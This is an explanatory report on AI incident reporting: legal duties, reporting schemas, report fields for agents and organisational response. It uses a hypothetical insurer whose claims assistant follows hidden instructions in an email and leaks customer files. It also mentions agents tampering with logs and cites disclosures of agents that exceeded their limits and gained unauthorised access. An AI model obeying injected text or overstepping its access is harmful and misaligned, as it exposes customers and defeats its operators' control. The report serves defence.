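Article 73 would not apply to this assistant even if the high-risk rules were already in effect, because the AI Act treats pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not the handling of repair claims. If the assistant also helped to price health policies, it would be harder to tell whether Article 73 required a report. Data protection is a fundamental right, but 4,000 customers might or might not be "large scale". Whether the insurer had breached the GDPR would also depend on whether its security was adequate, not on the theft alone. A regulator could take months to decide that, but the report is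 due within 15 days.

The company that made the assistant may have a duty to report under the Cyber Resilience Act. Prighter's *Chapter 8 (Art. 66 - 71)* records that the Act's reporting rules took effect in September. Manufacturers must report a vulnerability once there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it, even if no serious harm followed. This is close to the trigger that Article 73 lacks. However, the Act mostly excludes services that run entirely in the cloud, and the insurer deleted the conversation log that would have been the best evidence.

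### Its American twin

Now suppose the same theft happens to an American insurer with listed shares and annual revenue of $5 billion.

The SEC requires listed companies to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days, and this duty will continue alongside CIRCIA, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, and it may not unreasonably delay that decision. By IBM's estimate, the average American breach would cost about 0.2% of this insurer's revenue, so the theft would probably not be material unless the insurer expected lawsuits or a large loss of customers. The theft could become material if the insurer found that the assistant had been sending out files for a year, but without a conversation log it may discover this late or not at all.

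CIRCIA would be more likely to require a report if it were in force. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) says that the final rule was still under White House review on 11 November, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. An adviser at Kiteworks estimates that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. A large insurer would be one of them because financial services is among the 16 sectors covered.

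The rule applies to an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes" information or a system without lawful authority, so an attack that a filter blocked would not count. The working definition presented at the NIST workshop is broader because it also includes imminent danger. The incident must also be substantial. The loss of 4,000 claims files may well meet that test, but this depends on the facts, and the rule's final wording could differ. The insurer would have 72 hours to report after it reasonably believed that such an incident had occurred.

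The California and New York AI laws don't apply to an insurer that only uses a model. They also wouldn't require the model's developer to report this theft, because the theft caused no deaths or injuries and posed no catastrophic risk.

Companies are most likely to have to report an AI security incident under a law that isn't about AI. Every American state requires companies to notify residents after a breach of certain sensitive personal data, and many also require insurers to inform the state insurance regulator. Whether the duty applies depends on what the breached files contained, such as bank details or medical information.

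### One channel or several?

The European insurer has to send at least four reports about one theft: three to its financial supervisor and one to the data protection authority. The first ones are due while its staff are still trying to find the cause. A single reporting channel would give them more time for that work.

It would also make patterns easier to see. If the same hidden text hijacked AI assistants at an insurer, a hospital and a shop, three authorities might each hold one report without knowing about the others. CISA redesigned its voluntary reporting form in November partly to find such connections, by having organisations describe attacks in standard terms.

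Governments are trying to reduce duplicate reporting. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, for reports under NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and some other laws. In the US, CIRCIA would excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it has already reported to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA, according to National Law Review. That could help the defence contractors and subcontractors that already report to the Department of Defense, of which there are 72,000 according to Infosecurity Magazine.

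The draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act removes some duplicate reports. Where NIS2 or DORA already requires a report, the AI Act requires reports on certain high-risk systems only for infringements of fundamental rights. This reduces companies' paperwork, but AI authorities may not hear about an attack on a power grid's AI unless someone tells them.

Separate channels have advantages too. A financial supervisor needs to know within hours whether other firms are in danger, and a data protection authority needs to know whose data was compromised. One form for both would be long or would leave out something that one of them needs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that proposals for AI incident reporting have different and sometimes conflicting goals. Companies may also be less frank with an agency that offers help if a regulator that can fine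 them reads the same report. A central store of reports about unpatched weaknesses would also be a very attractive target for attackers.

The best arrangement for confidential reports is probably a single entry point that sends each authority only the parts it needs. Companies would enter the basic facts once, and each authority could keep its own questions and deadlines. The operator would still have to protect the stored reports and restrict who can read what. Disclosure to investors should stay separate because it is public, and details of an unfixed weakness would help other attackers. A shared entry point would not help with the hijacked recruitment system unless lawmakers also changed what companies have to report.

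## What should an incident report contain?

A report on an attack on an AI system should record the harm, what the system read, what it did next and whose permissions it used. The official forms cover the harm well but the attack poorly. Researchers have proposed better fields for describing attacks, including attacks on agents, but no standards body has yet turned them into a finished standard.

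### The OECD's 29 criteria

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the form that most official work now builds on. It collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its news monitor, its portal for product recalls, and the AI Incident Database. It kept the ten that appeared in at least three of them and added 19 as essential, such as who is submitting the report.

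Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional. This suits a form that anyone may fill in, because a customer who gets a suspicious call may not know which system leaked their details. A company reporting its own incident should know more, and Perset and colleagues expect some reporting systems to make further criteria mandatory.

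The form suits policymakers. Many of the answers are multiple choice, so a government could count, for example, how many healthcare incidents caused physical harm. But almost none of the form is about attacks. The nearest criterion is a checkbox, with room for a short explanation, for use of the AI system in an "unintended/wrongful way", which would cover both a pupil cheating with a chatbot and a thief hijacking one.

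*When it comes to AI incidents* warns that this gap could stop security teams from adopting the form. Before publishing details of an attack, a security team needs to know how easily someone could repeat it, how many attackers already know about it and which other products share the weak component. The article proposes either adding a security extension to the form or openly leaving security incidents out of it.

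### Separate records for the weakness and the incident

To design a reporting scheme, Bieringer and colleagues held calls in mid-2024 with twelve specialists in fields such as AI security testing and market oversight, and asked each what they wanted from it. Their scheme has 17 fields for a vulnerability and 18 for an incident, and each record lists the ID numbers of related records. All incidents involving the same flaw can therefore be linked to one vulnerability record, and anyone who later discovers that the flaw also affects another version has to correct only that record.

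The vulnerability record describes the model, its system prompt, the attack, and the origin of the data, model weights and code. The incident record covers who had access to what, which protections were in place and whether the attacker got around them. In one sample answer, the developers had trained the model to resist one kind of manipulated input, but the attack used another. Other defenders can learn much more from this detail than from a record that only confirms security measures were in place.

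Three members of the group tested the scheme by tagging five incidents from public databases. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags the coders shared divided by the number of different tags they used. Scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 and averaged 0.71. If two people each gave an incident ten tags, a score of 0.71 would mean that about eight were the same. The coders disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less experience than the third. They also had trouble deciding whether an incident could affect other AI systems.

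These results are encouraging, but the test covered only five incidents, and the coders had helped design the form. A claims manager using the form for the first time will probably agree less often with others who use it.

ChatGPT did worse, with an agreement with the human coders of about 0.55, or about seven shared tags in the ten-tag example. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that language models should only support human coders. This was fair for the model they used, but they do not name the version, and much more capable models have come out since. Somebody should repeat the test with a newer model, since it would be inexpensive to run.

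Early readers called the scheme bureaucratic and said it required information that the person reporting did not have or that a company would not want to share. Bieringer and colleagues responded that users may leave any field blank, which makes reports easier to file but harder to compare.

### ETSI's specification and its missing part

ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, published two of three planned parts of its specification in March 2026.

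ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) defines a short directory entry to help people find reports. Each entry gives the name, address and contact details of a database, a specification or another directory. Anyone can run a copy of the directory, so it needs no central authority. ETSI modelled it on GCVE, a decentralised counterpart to the CVE system. An insurer could use the directory to look for databases that record similar attacks, although each database might use a different form.

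ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) contains the common record, which has 30 fields: the OECD's 29 criteria and a version number. The version number and seven of the OECD's criteria are mandatory. Like the OECD's form, the record therefore has no specific field for the attack method, the account involved or the logs.

It also has errors. The list of severity levels includes "incident" twice and omits the OECD's "disaster". The list of AI tasks omits "content generation", which is what most chatbots do, though a reporter can type it in. The machine-readable version has placeholders marked "tbd" and lacks several commas, so software could not parse it as printed, which suggests that nobody tried to load the file before publication. All of these errors are easy to fix.

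The missing attack fields presumably belong in Part 3, which Part 1 calls the "Security Container". Part 3 does not appear to be out yet, since the responsible committee's web page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, lists only the first two parts. Bieringer and colleagues write that ETSI chose their scheme as the basis for a standard on exchanging security information. They probably mean Part 3, because Part 2 follows the OECD instead. For now, a company that uses ETSI's record has to describe an attack in free text, which is hard to search or count.

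### The ISO/IEC draft

The OECD has asked the international standards bodies ISO and IEC to turn its framework into a standard, ISO/IEC 25870. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, by the standard's editor, Garris, describes a working draft that has 36 data elements in five categories and is meant to stay compatible with the OECD's form. Garris gives October 2027 as the target date, and ISO lists the standard as still under development.

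The draft defines an incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", so an attack that a filter blocks can count. Because ETSI's definition requires actual harm, the two forms will produce different totals even where their fields match.

The original proposal, published by the British standards body BSI as *ISO/IEC NP 25870*, includes cybersecurity incidents but does not aim to prove that the AI system caused them. That would take an investigation by the appropriate authority. Leaving the cause open is sensible for a first report, which a company often has to write before it knows the cause, but it makes the standard unlikely to replace a proper security record.

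The European Commission wants its reporting approach under Article 73 of the AI Act to align with the OECD's framework. Most official forms will probably be built around the OECD's criteria, and security teams will need an extension to all of them.

### What a report on an agent needs

Bieringer and colleagues do not cover AI agents, but in September 2026 Pustozerova and colleagues published a preliminary list of 17 elements for reports on compromised agents. Two editors compiled it from the contributions of 23 experts, who did not necessarily endorse the parts outside their own field. The list is expert opinion, and the group reports no trial of it on real incidents. Still, most of the elements are easy to justify with the example of the European insurer, whose claims assistant followed instructions hidden in an email and sent 4,000 customer files to a stranger.

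The most important part of an incident report is the runtime trace, which includes the messages, the model's reasoning and the text in the model's context at each step. Agents combine tools and data while they work, so the conditions behind an incident may never have occurred during testing. The insurer's design documents describe a system that opens files to process claims. Only the trace would show that it opened these files because of a sentence in a repair estimate.

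An incident report should record what the agent read from memory separately from what it wrote there. If the assistant saved the hidden instruction on Monday and acted on it on Thursday, an investigator who checked only Thursday's records would find no malicious email. The insurer needs a full copy of any memory the agent can write to, but a version number is enough for a data source the agent cannot change.

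Provenance means where each piece of data came from. The words "send the files to the auditor" could be a legitimate instruction from the insurer's compliance department or an attack by a stranger, and it may not be possible to tell which from the text alone.

Pustozerova and colleagues also separate the autonomy an agent has by design from the autonomy it had during the incident. Suppose the insurer's rules required an employee to approve every outgoing document. If an employee approved 4,000 documents without looking at them, the insurer needs a better approval step, but if somebody had switched approval off, the insurer needs to control who can do that. ETSI's record has a field for the maximum level of autonomy, but its value would be the same in both cases.

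An agent may have access to twenty tools but use only two, so the report should identify the ones it used and include the exact requests it sent them and their responses. With those details, an investigator can tell a malicious tool from a harmless one that a hijacked agent misused.

The report should record whether the agent acted with its own permissions or an employee's. If the assistant used the permissions of the employee on duty, the insurer should check that employee's account too. The report should also trace the chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started the task. If a trusted employee orders an agent to do something dangerous, whether that is a security incident depends on what the employee had permission to order.

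Finally, the report has to list the agents that took part, the messages they exchanged and the protocol that connected them. Suppose one agent summarises incoming emails and another opens customer files. The first might copy the hidden instruction into its summary, and the second might follow it because it treats the first agent's output as trusted. Each agent would be performing its assigned task, and the fault would be visible only in the message between them.

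Ezell and colleagues' earlier framework for incidents involving agents did not focus on attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues added memory reads and writes, delegation and communication between agents because attackers can exploit them.

Such records are hard to use when systems' clocks disagree or when logs describe actions too literally. If the database's clock is two minutes slow, the assistant may seem to have opened the files before the email arrived. A web agent's log may record only the screen position of a click when the investigator needs to know that the agent pressed "approve".

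### The insurer's report

The table combines fields from Bieringer and colleagues with those for agents. "Known" means that the insurer can fill in the field, "lost" that the evidence no longer exists at the insurer, and "supplier" that another company would have to provide it. (Some of the details are new inventions.)

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The insurer's head of security | Known |
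| Dates | The theft took one night. The insurer discovered it 40 days later. | Known |
| AI system and its purpose | Claims assistant that reads email, opens customer files and sends documents | Known |
| Model version | The contract names the product but not the exact version in use that night | Supplier |
| System prompt | Copy from the assistant's settings | Known |
| Suspected attack | Indirect prompt injection, in white text in a repair estimate | Known |
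| Origin of the text | Sender's address and time of arrival, from the email archive | Known |
| Attacker's intent | Deliberate, because the text invents an "auditor" | Known |
| Messages and retrieved text | The insurer deleted the conversation log after 30 days | Lost |
| Model's reasoning | The provider does not show it to customers | Supplier |
| Changes to memory | The insurer can read the memory as it is now, but not what changed that night | Lost |
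| Intended autonomy | No approval needed to open files or send documents | Known |
| Actual autonomy | The assistant worked alone overnight | Known |
| Tools available | Email and the claims database | Known |
| Files opened | 5,500 that day, about 4,000 more than usual | Known |
| Files sent, and where | Only the conversation log recorded outgoing documents | Lost |
| Account used | The assistant's own database account | Known |
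| Who started the task | No employee. The assistant handles new email automatically. | Known |
| Other agents or models | The insurer set up none, but the supplier's service may use some | Supplier |
| Safeguards | Whether the supplier's filter checked the email, and what it found | Supplier |
| Harm | Claims details of about 4,000 customers exposed, and callers using them | Known |
| Response so far | The insurer suspended the assistant and told the authorities | Known |
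| Risk to others | Whether the same text reached the supplier's other customers | Supplier |

The insurer can fill in 15 of the 23 fields. It could also complete all seven of the OECD's mandatory criteria, using the email as supporting material. A report may therefore be complete by the OECD's standard but contain nothing about what the assistant read or sent that night.

The insurer most needs the three lost fields, because they would connect the email to the theft and identify the victims. It should ask the model's provider at once for any copy of the requests, before the provider deletes that too.

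If an incident report leaves a field blank, a regulator can't tell whether the information was lost or a supplier has it. If the field is marked "lost" or "supplier" instead, the regulator knows whether to stop looking or ask the supplier.

### What to keep and what to disclose

The insurer should keep far more information than it discloses. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the two because investigators may need the full trace to reconstruct an attack, while most readers of a report don't need it and some shouldn't see it.

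The data protection authority needs to know how many people the theft affected and what kind of data it exposed, but it does not need the 4,000 files. The supplier needs the original email and the times of the assistant's requests so it can search its own records. Other insurers could use the sender's address and a description of the trick. If the case goes to court, the insurer may have to produce the original logs and show that nobody altered them.

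For public reports, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend fixed categories instead of narrative text. Each category should be broad enough to contain several reports. "Insurer, Europe, 1,000 to 10,000 people affected" might describe only one company that month, and anyone who had heard rumours could identify it. "Financial services, more than 1,000 people" is safer but less informative. Categories also leave out details needed to understand an attack, so investigators and suppliers should get a narrative even if the public doesn't.

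Disclosing the weakness itself is harder. *When it comes to AI incidents* describes the usual practice of publishing a weakness widely if attackers already know about it, and otherwise keeping it secret until companies can patch their systems. However, there may never be a complete patch for prompt injection. The general trick of hiding white text is so well known that secrecy would achieve nothing. But if a particular wording gets past its supplier's filter, the insurer could reasonably withhold that wording until the supplier has improved the filter.

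A standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, will soon give companies more guidance on what records to keep. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, it covers the content, security and privacy of logs, and the European version is due in June 2027.

### How a report can cause harm

A report can leak secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens among their 17 elements because tokens help trace who did what. But anyone who copies a working token can log in with it, so the report should identify the token by a serial number instead, and the insurer should cancel the token before sending the report. Traces also contain personal data, because the assistant handles information about customers' accidents and injuries. Staff should remove what the recipient doesn't need from both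 the form and its attachments.

If the law requires companies to report incidents, an attacker could break into a company's system just to force the company to reveal how the system works. A competitor could also use published averages to work out how much a victim lost. Suppose a database publishes the average loss only for groups of at least five reports, and one company has reported a real loss. The competitor files four false reports of €1 million each, and the database then publishes an average of €1.8 million. The five losses add up to €9 million, so the real victim lost €5 million. Checking who submits reports would prevent this, but it would make anonymous reporting harder.

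The hidden instruction remains dangerous after the attack. If the insurer pastes it into the report and an authority uses an AI system to summarise incoming reports, the text could hijack that system too. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could use such systems to leak information or insert it into reports. It would be safer to put the original text in a separate, clearly labelled file that no AI system opens automatically.

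Attackers can also tamper with the evidence before anyone writes a report. A compromised agent that can edit its own logs could delete the record of a theft. An attacker who knows which events the reporting scheme covers could design an attack that avoids those events.

The best protection is to store the logs where the agent's account can only add entries. The logging system can also give each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone later changes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Neither measure helps if the entry was false when the agent wrote it. The database and the email server should therefore keep their own records of the agent's requests, which don't depend on the agent's account of its work.

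### How much is enough?

Detailed logs need less storage than they might seem to. Suppose the assistant handles 1,500 files a day and each produces 100,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 400 kilobytes. A full year of logs would take up about 220 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The stronger objections to keeping them are the risk of holding so much personal data and the work of protecting it.

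Writing the report is more of a burden. The two records of Bieringer and colleagues and the 17 elements for agents add up to 52 fields, some of which overlap. At ten minutes each, they would take nearly nine hours to fill in, while the same staff are looking for the cause and facing legal deadlines. A company that has to complete such a form for every incident may well classify fewer events as incidents.

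But a form that is too short produces reports nobody can use. Neither Bieringer and colleagues nor Pustozerova and colleagues settle which fields should be mandatory. The following minimum set combines elements of the schemes above, and no standards body has adopted or tested it.

1. A reference number, a contact and links to related reports
2. When the incident began, when it ended and when someone discovered it
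3. The AI system, the model version and the suppliers
4. What happened, in a few sentences, and whether an attack is confirmed, suspected or ruled out
5. The suspicious input, if any, and where it came from
6. The account the system used and what that account could reach
7. What the system did, including the data it opened, changed or sent
8. Whether a person approved those actions
9. Whether the incident affected the system's memory or other agents
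10. The harm so far, including "none known"
11. Whether other organisations may be at risk
12. What evidence exists, who has it and when they will delete it

Every field should accept "unknown", "lost" and "held by supplier" as answers. Reporters can leave out details of the training data, model weights and hardware until evidence suggests that the model contributed to the incident. The OECD's fields for industry, business function and AI principles are useful for statistics, but database staff can fill them in later from the incident description.

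The same set could serve both mandatory and voluntary reports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, designed its own list of components for mandatory reports but also recommends it as a guide for voluntary reports and reports by citizens.

The insurer could fill in eight of the twelve fields on the day it finds the email. The information for fields 3, 7, 9 and 11 would be partly or wholly lost, or held by a supplier. Field 12 is the most urgent because, to fill it in, the insurer would have to find out how long the model's provider keeps its copy of the requests.

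## How should an organisation run its incident reporting?

An organisation should make it easy and safe for people to report concerns about an AI system, and give one person on duty the authority to declare an incident and stop the system. That person should cut off the system's ability to act before anyone resets or deletes anything. The main guides describe mostly the same process, but differ on who decides and on whether speed or evidence comes first. Reporting to outsiders is harder, because the company that reports an incident bears the downsides while others get most of the benefit.

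### The published guides

Two guides deal specifically with AI. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff who may know little about generative AI. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards consortium OASIS, includes sample response plans (playbooks) that software can partly run.

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework and OWASP's guide both build on NIST's general advice on incident response. NIST (2025) revised that advice in April 2025 and now treats incident response as part of everything an organisation does to manage cyber risk. The Coalition for Secure AI maps its framework to the revised version, in which teams feed lessons back throughout an incident. OWASP published its guide three months after the revision but kept the older sequence, in which teams leave the lessons to a review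 at the end.

The guides also cover different events. The Coalition for Secure AI counts biased decisions and AI-written phishing as AI incidents. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), which is about sharing information between companies and government, leaves out fairness and ethics. A company can use any of them for attacks on its own AI, but it should decide in advance who handles a complaint about bias.

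### Raising a concern

Suppose the European insurer has repaired its claims assistant and put it back into service. One Tuesday at 9:10 a garage phones to ask why the assistant has emailed it a stranger's accident file.

Staff who answer the phone need to know where to pass on a report of an incident. OWASP recommends several dedicated channels, such as an email address and a phone number, and a way to report anonymously. The Coalition for Secure AI adds user complaints and supplier alerts to these channels. Automatic monitoring can't replace them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents include ordinary faults, so the share for attacks could be quite different.

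Incident reports should go to an address that the assistant does not read, or a hijacked assistant could see them and perhaps leak them. OWASP suggests a backup channel outside the organisation's own systems, such as the messaging app Signal.

OWASP also wants companies to teach employees that not every successful prompt injection needs reporting. That rule is sensible for a security analyst, but a claims handler can't tell a harmless oddity from the start of a theft. It would be better to let staff send a one-line report of anything strange and have the security team discard most of the reports.

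### Declaring an incident

By 9:25 a security analyst has confirmed that the assistant sent the file. OWASP lists seven things to consider before declaring an incident, including how critical the system is, whether data leaked, and whether the event looks like an attack or a malfunction.

Its severity scale scores five dimensions from 1 to 4, and the highest score sets the incident's overall severity. An incident with scores of 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 is therefore critical, although the average is only 1.8. This prevents four low scores from hiding a serious data leak, but one exaggerated score can make any incident critical. Microsoft argues that a severity scale can guide judgement but can't replace it, because a wrong answer about medicine is worse than a wrong answer in a quiz.

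An incident in which the assistant sent one file to one garage might score low, but that file could be the first of 4,000. The insurer should score the incident by what the assistant could have sent, and lower the score once it has confirmed from the logs that the assistant sent less.

A company that separates security incidents from AI failures can overlook a case that doesn't clearly belong to either category. In *Expect the unexpected*, a presentation from Google's trust and safety team, Kumakaw describes cybersecurity incidents as affecting a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and AI incidents as concerning a model's output and logic. The garage's complaint could be either until somebody investigates, so one team should receive both kinds and classify them later.

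The guides differ on who decides to shut the system down. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example, the incident commander, who runs the whole response, is accountable for declaring the incident and for taking the model offline. An AI engineer carries out both decisions, and the commander consults the lawyers before a shutdown. In OWASP's guide, a "model governance lead" decides whether to shut the system down or return to an earlier version, and also checks documentation and compliance.

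The commander is the better choice to decide whether to switch the model off during an attack, because the decision may be needed at night and the commander is already on duty. The governance lead probably knows more about what depends on the model, and could decide when it is safe to switch it back on. In a company with fewer than 200 employees, where OWASP expects a response team of five to seven people with several roles each, one person may hold both roles.

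### The first hour

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containing an incident. OWASP's example targets for a critical incident are to start containment within 15 minutes, remove the cause within four hours and restore the service within eight.

A company may not be able to save the assistant's logs and also stop a leak immediately. Copying a year of logs, about 220 gigabytes, takes half an hour over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the assistant were leaking files as fast as in the earlier theft, say 4,000 in an eight-hour night, it would leak another 250 while the logs were being copied.

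The way out is to treat stopping a system and cleaning it as separate steps. Taking away the assistant's permission to send documents stops the leak within a minute or so and destroys almost no evidence. Resetting its memory, which the Coalition for Secure AI lists as a way to contain systems with memory, may erase the attacker's instruction. The insurer could work in this order:

1. Block the assistant's account from sending or changing anything, but leave it running, because some evidence may exist only while it runs.
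2. Switch off the automatic deletion of logs and emails.
3. Copy the conversation logs, the memory, the system prompt and the settings, starting with the most recent.
4. Copy the database and email server logs.
5. Ask the model's provider to keep its copy of the requests and to confirm the model version.
6. Note who did what, and when, in case the evidence is needed in court.

The Coalition for Secure AI stresses keeping the model's raw output, since the same input may not produce it again. It also recommends copying the model's weights, but the insurer can't do this because it rents its model.

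Its sample playbook for prompt injection contradicts its own advice. When the malicious text comes from a retrieved document, the first step is to filter or remove the text, the next is to alert the security team, and the last is to record the details. The system is also left running with all its tools. A company that automated this playbook unchanged could delete its best evidence before anyone sees it.

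### Limiting the system

Containment depends on what the system can do. For a simple chatbot, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests stricter filters and limits on use. For a system that searches documents, it suggests quarantining the suspect source. For an agent, it suggests disabling tools and tightening permissions. OWASP advises checking which business processes rely on a model before taking it offline. If the model comes from an outside provider, the organisation may also need to cut the connection and replace its access keys.

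The insurer should probably stop the assistant completely for the first few hours and, once the email is quarantined, let the assistant draft replies for employees to check and send. Allowing drafts sooner would keep claims moving, but until the insurer has found the hidden text, it can't be sure that the drafts are safe, and a busy employee may approve a bad one.

### Telling others

The guides disagree about when to share information with other organisations. CISA asks its partners to share "early and often", while OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI put most sharing after the incident. The insurer can do both by sending out the attacker's address immediately and its analysis later. A possible timetable is:

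| Who | When | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The garage | During the first call | A request to forward the email and then delete the file |
| Staff who use the assistant | Before they use it again | Instructions for handling claims without it |
| The assistant's supplier and the model's provider | The same day | The suspicious email, the times of the requests and a request to keep records |
| Authorities | Within the legal deadlines, which a lawyer should check in the first hour | The facts so far, with the gaps marked |
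| Affected customers | As soon as the insurer knows who they are | Which details leaked and what kind of fraud to expect |
| Other insurers | The attacker's address at once, the method once the supplier has responded | Enough to search their own email |

The Coalition for Secure AI assigns providers responsibility for the robustness of the model and the security of the servers it runs on, and assigns their customers responsibility for prompts, application filters, compliance and detecting incidents. This division is reasonable, but the provider may hold evidence that a customer needs to detect an attack, which is another reason to settle access to records in the contract. If the supplier was compromised, OWASP recommends asking it for the root cause and a written statement that the problem is resolved, and testing the repaired version before relying on it.

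### Returning the lessons to the inventory and controls

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident. Reviewers should look for weaknesses in the system rather than someone to blame, and give every improvement an owner and a deadline. OWASP adds that companies should update their risk register, list of AI components and response plans.

In the insurer's case, the inventory might have described the assistant as a tool that "processes claims". It should also record that the assistant can email anyone, and the new control should restrict its emails to addresses registered for the claim. The insurer should then repeat the attack many times to check that the control works.

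Reviews often stop too early, at "the model was fooled". Ezell and colleagues point to a scheme from aviation that looks for causes at four levels. Applied to the insurer, it might give these answers:

- Unsafe act: the assistant emailed a customer's file to a stranger.
- Conditions that made it possible: a repair estimate contained hidden text.
- Supervision: nobody checked outgoing documents.
- Organisation: managers gave the assistant access to every file because that was quicker than setting limits.

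The insurer can do little about the first of these, but it can change the other three.

### Why firms stay silent

In HiddenLayer's 2026 survey, 85% of respondents supported mandatory disclosure of breaches, but 53% admitted withholding a report for fear of backlash, so at least 38% must have done both.

HiddenLayer calls this hypocrisy, but the two positions are consistent. A company that discloses a breach alone may lose customers to competitors that kept quiet about theirs. If every company had to disclose, customers would learn that breaches are common, and each company would suffer less from admitting one. A manager can sensibly want such a rule and still not want to go first. (The survey's press release doesn't specify to whom the respondents should have reported, so some of them may have broken the law and others may only have declined to publish something embarrassing.)

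Companies have other reasons to keep quiet. A report can expose a system prompt or a product design. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this concern with the Biological Weapons Convention, where worries about trade secrets contributed to weak verification. Lawyers may worry that a frank report will help the other side in a lawsuit. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that the work of removing personal data discourages companies from sharing what they know about attacks.

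Employees also stay silent about incidents, because someone who pasted a customer list into an unapproved chatbot can expect a reprimand for reporting it and will probably face no consequences if they don't.

### Remedies and their problems

Companies can share information in confidence. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), whose members warn each other about attacks, and the MITRE initiative does this for AI incidents across industries. Members usually label each message under the Traffic Light Protocol to show how widely it may be shared, from red for the recipients only to clear for the public. Confidentiality removes much of the fear of backlash, but small companies outside the group don't get the warnings, and researchers can't count the incidents. Members can also receive warnings without reporting their own incidents. CISA's scheme has this weakness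 because participation is voluntary.

Protecting employees who report incidents costs little, and a company can start without waiting for a new law. It can protect those who promptly report honest mistakes, but not those who commit deliberate violations or cover-ups, which answers the usual objection that protection excuses carelessness. Investigators can't ask an anonymous reporter what happened next, so a named contact who keeps the reporter's identity secret is more useful, though some employees will trust only an anonymous form.

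Mandatory reporting solves the problem that no company wants to be the first to report, but it also gives companies a reason not to look for compromises, because they must report any they know about. They may also describe a compromise as a malfunction. Requiring companies to keep logs would reduce both problems, as would smaller penalties for those that report quickly.

Near-miss reporting reveals weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues find that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The main objection is again volume, because filters block so many attacks. A narrower rule could cover only attacks that got past at least one control or used a new method. For example, an organisation would report an email that got past the filter and had its instructions followed by the assistant, even if the mail server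 then blocked the file from being sent, but not an email that the filter caught in the usual way.

### How far does the comparison with aviation hold?

European aviation combines several of these remedies. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, Regulation 376/2014 has both mandatory and voluntary reporting, requires identities to be removed, and follows a "just culture", in which people aren't punished for honest mistakes. Gross negligence and deliberate violations get no protection. Pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers must report certain events within 72 hours. The regulation is good evidence that an organisation can require people to report and still treat them leniently when they do.

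The comparison works best inside a company. A claims handler who notices the assistant behaving strangely is in much the same position as a mechanic who finds a loose bolt that they may have failed to tighten. Both will report the problem more readily if they don't expect punishment. An employer can adopt all three elements for its own staff by requiring reports of certain events, protecting honest reporters and leaving names out of the lessons it circulates.

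Aviation is a weaker model for reports between companies because just culture mainly protects individuals from their employers and the authorities. The insurer fears losing customers, and no regulator can make them stay. Removing the insurer's name from a report won't help much if it has to notify 4,000 victims. A near miss has no victims to notify, so the insurer's identity could stay secret. The aviation model therefore suits near misses best, which most AI reporting rules leave out.

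AI incident reports also differ from aviation reports because they can help attackers. Criminals are unlikely to benefit from a report about a confusing cockpit switch, but they could use one about a prompt that gets past a popular filter. An AI scheme would therefore have to delay or restrict some of its most useful lessons.

Aviation also has better evidence, and the people who report incidents are better trained. Airliners carry flight recorders, while many AI systems keep no full record of what they read. Pilots and mechanics are licensed and know what a dangerous event looks like, but almost any office worker may be using an AI assistant without such training. Copying aviation's reporting rules without its recorders and training would produce many reports that nobody could investigate.

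### Two suppliers' disclosures

Pustozerova and colleagues cite public statements by OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. OpenAI's statement is about the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's is about incidents during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had attacked these agents, so the incidents are not AI security incidents at the two suppliers. Both statements raise the question of what outsiders need from a supplier that reports its own failure.

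An organisation should tell the victims about an incident before anyone else. A supplier can reasonably make a public statement before its analysis is complete if that lets others act sooner. The statement should give the dates of the break-in, its discovery and the first warning to the victim, because outsiders need them to work out how long the victim went unwarned.

A customer that tests its own security with AI agents can treat either incident as a reason to check the limits it places on those agents. Its network should block them from reaching other organisations' systems, whatever instructions the agents have been given. A customer like the insurer, which uses a model only to process claims, has little to do in response.

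Hugging Face's customers have more urgent questions, such as whether the agents saw their files or access keys. OpenAI has the record of what its agents did, and Hugging Face knows who owns which accounts and files, so the two companies have to combine their records to answer these questions. Suppliers could make such disclosures more useful by starting with a short list of checks for customers, even if the only entry is that no action is needed.
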